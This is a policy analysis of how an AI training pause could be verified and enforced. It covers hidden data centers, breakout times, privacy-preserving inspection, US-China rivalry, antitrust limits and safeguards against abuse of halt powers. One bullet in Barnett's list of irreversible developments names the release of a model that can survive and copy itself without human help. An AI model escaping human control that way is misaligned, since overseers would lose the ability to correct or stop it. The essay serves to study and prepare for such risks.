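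The figure of 10,000 rests on only one analysis, by Joshua Clymer. His program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

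Electricity records also may not reveal a data center that is small or has its own power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to examine each one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. A state could also keep its site off the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts.

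More efficient chips make this worse. According to the same study, chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, in three years a 10-megawatt building could do the work of about 41,000 H100s and look no different from outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as compute limits fall, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other controls do. Monitoring known chips gets more expensive as more of them need monitoring, but it still works. Hidden chips give off fainter signs, and inspectors have more buildings to search. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years inspectors would be looking for about 1,100 H100s instead of 10,000, in a building with a cooling system like a supermarket's.

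People can reveal what satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spying, interviews and whistleblowing as highly feasible within a year. But a small site has fewer employees who might talk.

### Training spread over many sites

A violator could also avoid large buildings by training one model on many small clusters connected over the internet. The MIRI draft forbids this, but inspectors would still have to find the clusters.

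In April 2026 MIRI summarized a study that used a simulation to estimate how well training spread across many sites would work at scales nobody has yet tried. In response, MIRI added a rule that an unregistered cluster may have no more fast memory than 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the violator to use five times as many sites.

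The violator would then have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI expects a technician to report them or an inspection of one site to lead to the others. The argument is fairly strong for a project of that size. If 500 technicians each have a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that all of them stay silent is below 1%. The argument is weaker for a state that can use soldiers and punish their families, and for a smaller model that needs only a few dozen sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests relying on whistleblowers and on tracking each chip from owner to owner, since both can work even when the clusters are too small for inspectors to find.

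### Breakout time

Inspectors don't have to make violations impossible. They have to notice them early enough for someone to act. The breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of a violation, to reach the prohibited result, and an agreement is safe only if:

breakout time > detection time + response time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this idea and aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI training, the breakout time depends on the number of chips and the size of the run. These times assume H100s at 40% utilization:

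| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If inspectors need four months to find a hidden site and governments need another two to shut it down, the violator has six months, enough for 10,000 H100s to do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspections on this timeline can't enforce a lower ceiling against such a site, because the violator will already have exceeded it. To enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on the same timeline, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 160 H100s, which would fit in two containers.

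Exceeding a compute ceiling isn't yet a disaster, so a low ceiling is useful even if inspectors can't enforce it exactly. It keeps everyone's starting point further from the danger. If danger begins at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator with 10,000 hidden H100s would need four years to get there from nothing. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, starting from a legal model would save little of that time. Under a ceiling of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the violator could copy a legal model and reach the danger point with another 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about ten months.

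That advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, the four years would fall to about five months for a violator who starts two years from now. Inspectors and governments need six months, so they would have to work faster, find smaller sites, or slow the research that makes training more efficient.

A growing supply of chips also shortens the time available to respond to a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, during which both keep adding compute. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader, but after two years it would need fewer than six. Gan subtracts the time a government takes to carry out its response from this catch-up time and calls the remainder the response window. The numbers illustrate the model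 and are not estimates of what the United States or China could do. Still, they suggest that a long pause should limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

A state could also break the agreement openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s, everyone would know the same day, but it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a month. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues lets states keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on the other states to respond quickly. They discuss the objection that this is too permissive. Dismantling the chips and the factories might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more.

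### Why more assurance exposes more secrets

Faster detection usually requires more access, which also lets inspectors learn things unrelated to the pause. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, compares this with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors on the ground could also spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

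The essay considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Verifying it could expose sensitive information, and verifying a pause would raise the same problem. A monitor checking a data center may want to know how many chips it has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use this information to work out how quickly the host country can mobilize its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites work for the military. Even summaries could reveal how often a company runs experiments. The rival could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI.

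States can respond by sharing less, but that leaves more doubt about whether everyone is complying, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive inspections. The essay therefore proposes monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. According to the essay, nobody knows whether this would work against another state.

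Harack and colleagues propose a design that might come close:

1. Equipment in the developer's data center calculates digital fingerprints of the code and data in each computation. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, from which they can't reconstruct the originals.
2. The developer sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both states have built and guard together.
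3. The neutral data center checks that the originals match the fingerprints, so the developer can't substitute something harmless.
4. It runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

Some leading chips can already produce such fingerprints with a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data secret while a chip processes it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this feature would hold up against every state that might attack it. Harack and colleagues also suggest producing the fingerprints in network equipment, which doesn't depend on the chips' security, but they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown. If both methods were used, a cheat would have to defeat two separate systems.

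Simple instruments, such as the power meters and network monitors that the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions, which report any tampering, expose fewer secrets because they can't reveal what a computation contains. That also limits what inspectors can prove about it. Delaying the reports would also protect secrets, since old data about a rival's chips is less useful, but it would increase the detection time. With a one-month delay at the 10,000-chip site, the developer could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP before inspectors saw the first day's readings.

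Military sites are probably the hardest case, because states will want to exclude them from inspection and a violator would want to use them. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from other sensitive facilities, so that inspectors can enter the data centers without seeing those facilities. This separation helps with ordinary data centers but not with those that do secret work themselves.

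### When one company pauses on its own

A company's pause is easier to verify than a state's. A company can't easily hide a large cluster, because its suppliers, landlords and many of its employees would know. It may also have legal reasons to be truthful, since a company that misleads investors risks lawsuits. Anthropic, for example, mentioned its delayed training run in a stock market filing.

Outsiders can check much less than they could under a treaty, because no inspector has the right to enter, no agreed rule defines what has to stop, and the company decides what to publish. OpenAI resumed training three weeks before the public learned that its September pause was over, so outsiders probably couldn't have told whether the pause had begun either.

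OpenAI paused only some of its training in the summer, and its data centers went on serving customers, so satellite images and electricity records wouldn't have helped. A power meter with a program like the one from Kimpson and colleagues might reveal a large training run, but an alarm could also have come from the smaller runs that OpenAI openly continued. Verifying a pause that narrow requires the company's records of which jobs ran, on which chips and from which weights.

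Embedded evaluators could examine such records if they had access to them, and cloud companies could compare the records with the bills they issued. Neither check would need the neutral data centers or specialized sensors that rival states might require. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. A company that wants others to believe in its pause could therefore publish, in advance, an exact list of what it will stop, and let an evaluator confirm the stop and the restart on the day each happens.

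## Whether rival companies and states would keep to a shared limit

Even a company that could prove its pause would first have to want one. Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose pausing because they expect rivals to carry on. Their argument runs like this:

1. A pause binds only the developers who obey it.
2. The others continue.
3. Who leads in AI matters more than how fast it advances.
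4. Therefore, a pause makes things worse, because it hands the lead to someone less careful.

The effect of a pause depends on who pauses. If the others continue at the same speed, a pause delays the most advanced AI by the length of the pause or by the pausing side's lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose a company two months ahead of its nearest rival stops for a year. The most advanced AI arrives two months late, and the company ends up ten months behind. If the company stops for six weeks instead, the most advanced AI arrives six weeks late and the company keeps a small lead.

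### One company

Anthropic used to promise to stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 drops this promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead it requires for a pause.

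According to a summary from Fudan University, a June 2026 report, apparently by Anthropic, argues that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety goals. The report therefore proposes a pause that takes effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and can verify that the others have stopped.

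Events in the autumn partly support this. While Anthropic put off its next pretraining run, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. But rivals do copy some forms of restraint. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised the same, though it has given them less access so far. Hosting evaluators costs a company much less than leaving chips idle, so OpenAI's promise is weak evidence that anyone would copy a long pause.

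The claim that the leader's identity matters most is harder to test. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in front, but admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's own standards are far too low. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Every leading developer can claim to be the careful one, so the argument that a careful company should lead would justify all of them in continuing.

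Amodei's own first essay on pacing gives a reason to doubt that who leads AI development matters more than how fast it goes. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones might fail. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If extra time would help that much, a slow race won by a somewhat less careful company could be safer than a fast race won by Anthropic.

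### All US companies

A federal law could bind every US company, which would leave Chinese companies as the nearest rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a US pause longer than that would put one of them ahead.

ChinaTalk doubts that rival companies and states would keep to a shared limit. Chinese companies save effort by following closely behind the leaders. They train on the outputs of US models (distillation), use methods that others have already proven, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. The top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that this difference alone should give the US a lead of about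 13 months, and that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months. The institute had little evidence for its distillation estimate, but the remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch AI observed.

These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much of their lead US companies would lose if a compute limit applied only to them. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, each of the four doublings in a sixteenfold advantage adds 3.25 months. The remaining lead depends on whether followers always recover half of the underlying lead or a fixed 6.5 months.

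| US compute advantage | Lead without following | Lead if followers recover half | Lead if followers recover 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company reallocates its compute so that capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of the total. This would reduce the advantage to just under five times, and the US lead would eventually settle at one to four months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. That seems right for moderate limits but doubtful for severe ones.

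US companies could also wait an extra six months before releasing finished models. Chinese companies would then get new models to learn from about six months later, so the gap between them might hardly change. The delay would give testers more time, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside US companies.

US companies would lose less by slowing down if their models were better protected against copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasted and other companies matched it, the US lead might approach 13 months. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defenses. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and customers can still see the actions a model takes while programming, even if its reasoning is hidden.

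So US companies probably have some room to slow down without an agreement with China, but the Trump administration has refused to use it. In September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). He has since softened a little. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

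On 3 December, signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the steps the article lists limits compute or the pace of development.

### Antitrust law

Without a law, US companies could slow down together only by agreement, and an agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts use two tests:

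- Under the per se rule, they condemn price fixing, market division and bare restrictions on output without looking at the actual effects.
- Under the rule of reason, they weigh the benefits of a restraint for competition against the harm, if the restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration.

If three companies promised each other not to train any model above 10²⁶ FLOP for a year, a plaintiff could describe this as competitors agreeing to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save the agreement if a court saw it that way. Safety might not be much of a defense under the rule of reason either. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures, and the Court rejected the argument.

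According to Holland & Knight, a court would look much more favorably on companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. But then no company would know whether its rivals were slowing down. A company may also slow down alone, which is clearly legal because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, but this kind of pause is the most exposed to the argument that rivals will pull ahead.

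The main safe harbor is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research and production ventures under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. This could help companies that set up a shared laboratory to test their models. The Act is poorly suited to a pause, because its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research. It also protects standards bodies but not the companies that take part in them, so forming their planned body would not protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from a claim that they had agreed to slow down. The law firm Holland & Knight calls the Act's protection only partial.

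Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, such as mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect the companies. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to support prices, even if officials had known of and approved it. A letter in which the Justice Department says it doesn't intend to sue would be more useful, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs. Congress could exempt a specific agreement, preferably with an expiry date and a ban on discussing prices or customers. Most simply, Congress could impose the limit itself, because companies that each obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another.

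### The United States and China

A limit that bound both the United States and China would remove most of the competitive objection, at least for now, since Trump suggests that no other country is close. It would not satisfy Amodei, who has two other reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If he wouldn't, competition with China is not his deciding reason for opposing a pause.

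The US and Chinese governments are talking, but they have agreed on very little. On 24 September, the day of his talks with Xi in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit still produced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

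US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for pre-release tests of advanced models before their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against safety risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

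The most specific result is the two presidents' agreement, reported by Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Nothing announced so far limits training, inference or chips. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

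If rival governments did agree on a limit, each would keep to it only if that looked better than breaking it. In an invented example, a government values winning the race at 20, a shared pause at 10, losing at 0, and a disaster that strikes everyone at −100. The risk of disaster is the same whether one side races or both do, and if both race without a disaster, each has an even chance of winning. With these values, the government's choice depends heavily on how likely it thinks a disaster is.

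| Risk of disaster from racing | Value of racing while the rival pauses | Value if both pause | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 10 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | Pause if more than 82% sure that the rival will |
| 20% | −4 | 10 | Pause if more than 36% sure that the rival will |

A government that sees little danger will cheat unless the other side can catch and punish it. A government that sees more danger wants to pause as long as its rival does, so good inspections may be enough to reassure it. Evidence of danger could help an agreement as much as better monitoring equipment. Bessent's public position is closer to the first row of the table. He says the United States "must stay ahead" and that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models is for US laboratories to keep working at the frontier.

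An equal limit would preserve the existing US lead, so China might want something in return, such as access to chips. Washington is instead tightening that access. After the Commerce Department's new chip restrictions in November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Amodei wants both safety coordination with China and strict export controls. The controls would give US companies more time and the US government more to bargain with, but they would also give China a reason to suspect that a shared limit is another way to hold it back.

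Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. He thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept something similar for AI, but might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

### Whether governments can afford to wait

Barnett's larger argument in *The Closing Window* is that governments which wait for such a moment may find that they can no longer act. He describes 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain. They concern the control of hardware, the usefulness of training limits, the existence of dangerous models, and politics. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse:

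- more efficient algorithms
- new methods that need much less compute or gain capabilities through longer inference
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- its release or theft
- the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help

He considers six others hard to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them and society's growing dependence on AI. The last four, such as companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible.

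Barnett's evidence that the window for restraint is already closing is mainly a set of trends. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, although most chips are still in US data centers. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train models across many sites. Companies are also racing to automate AI research, and once they succeed, restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less. These trends show that restraint is getting harder, but Barnett admits that nobody knows when it will become impossible, and concludes that governments should act early.

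Political conditions for a limit have improved in some ways. In the second half of 2026, Congress received two bills that would allow emergency orders, the United States and China opened an incident channel, and Nvidia announced mandatory tracking software for some foreign customers. Waiting may therefore make a limit easier to agree on but harder to enforce. But incidents drive much of the political change, and the next one could be large.

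Barnett's recommendations would let AI development continue. He wants governments to track chips, preserve the narrow supply chain, fund monitoring technology and require companies to report capabilities and incidents. Governments could also discourage direct chip sales to small buyers and give those buyers access through large cloud providers, which would keep the chips in a few places. As a first diplomatic step, the United States and China could tell each other where their major AI data centers are.

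The Institute for Progress also wants to prepare, but it is less sure that a slowdown will be necessary. In the institute's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that automated AI research might sharply accelerate progress, but that the size of the effect and the risks are uncertain. If a slowdown became necessary, governments would first define thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed one, governments would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues think this would be impossible without preparation.

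They accept only measures that would be worth having even if the danger never appeared. A measure should cost little, target only work that could lead to serious, irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI or putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. For example, they want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and to require incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They would leave the publication of scientific findings voluntary. They also make recommendations on verification technology, diplomacy and extending the US lead over China.

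Fist and colleagues also worry about a political backlash. If AI causes serious disruption and officials have prepared nothing better, lawmakers may resort to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centers.

Waiting for a threshold works only if someone can recognize it in time, and Barnett argues for acting early because nobody may be able to. But both plans begin with much the same steps, so a government could start on them without deciding whether or when to slow down.

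### Abuse of the power to halt or allot compute

Preparing the means to stop AI development also creates a power that someone could misuse. A president could halt a company that criticized him, or officials could give a favored company a larger quota. Large companies could also shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance because of Amodei's proposals. Fist and colleagues reject some measures altogether because of this danger. One of their criteria is to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

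Requiring several approvers is one safeguard. Suppose three officials decide independently, and each would support an abusive order 10% of the time and a justified one 90% of the time.

| Who must agree | Abusive orders that pass | Justified orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 90% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

A majority does better than a single official on both counts, while requiring unanimity blocks more than a quarter of the justified orders. The benefit disappears if the officials aren't independent. Three people whom the same president can dismiss may act like a single official, so a law could give one vote to a judge or to someone chosen by the opposition party.

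Collecting votes takes time, which matters in an emergency, so a law could let one official order a three-day pause, require a majority vote to extend it to 30 days, and require a court's consent after that. A time limit protects a company only if renewal is hard, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing an order.

An appeal is most useful when it is quick, because a company that wins after six months may already have lost its customers and staff. Judges need access to secret evidence and to experts neither side has chosen. Otherwise they will probably defer to the government whenever it cites national security.

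The power to allot compute is easier to abuse unnoticed than the power to halt its use. People notice when a large company has to stop, but an official who favors one company can hold back a rival's quota for months by asking for more documents. A published formula and the same deadlines for every applicant would make favoritism easier to detect. They would also help small companies that can't afford many lawyers.

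None of these safeguards restrains a government that exempts itself. If a halt applied to companies but not to military or intelligence projects, the government could keep building the systems it had forbidden to everyone else, perhaps with the companies' idle chips and staff. A rival state would have to assume this was happening, and would have little reason to keep to the agreement itself.
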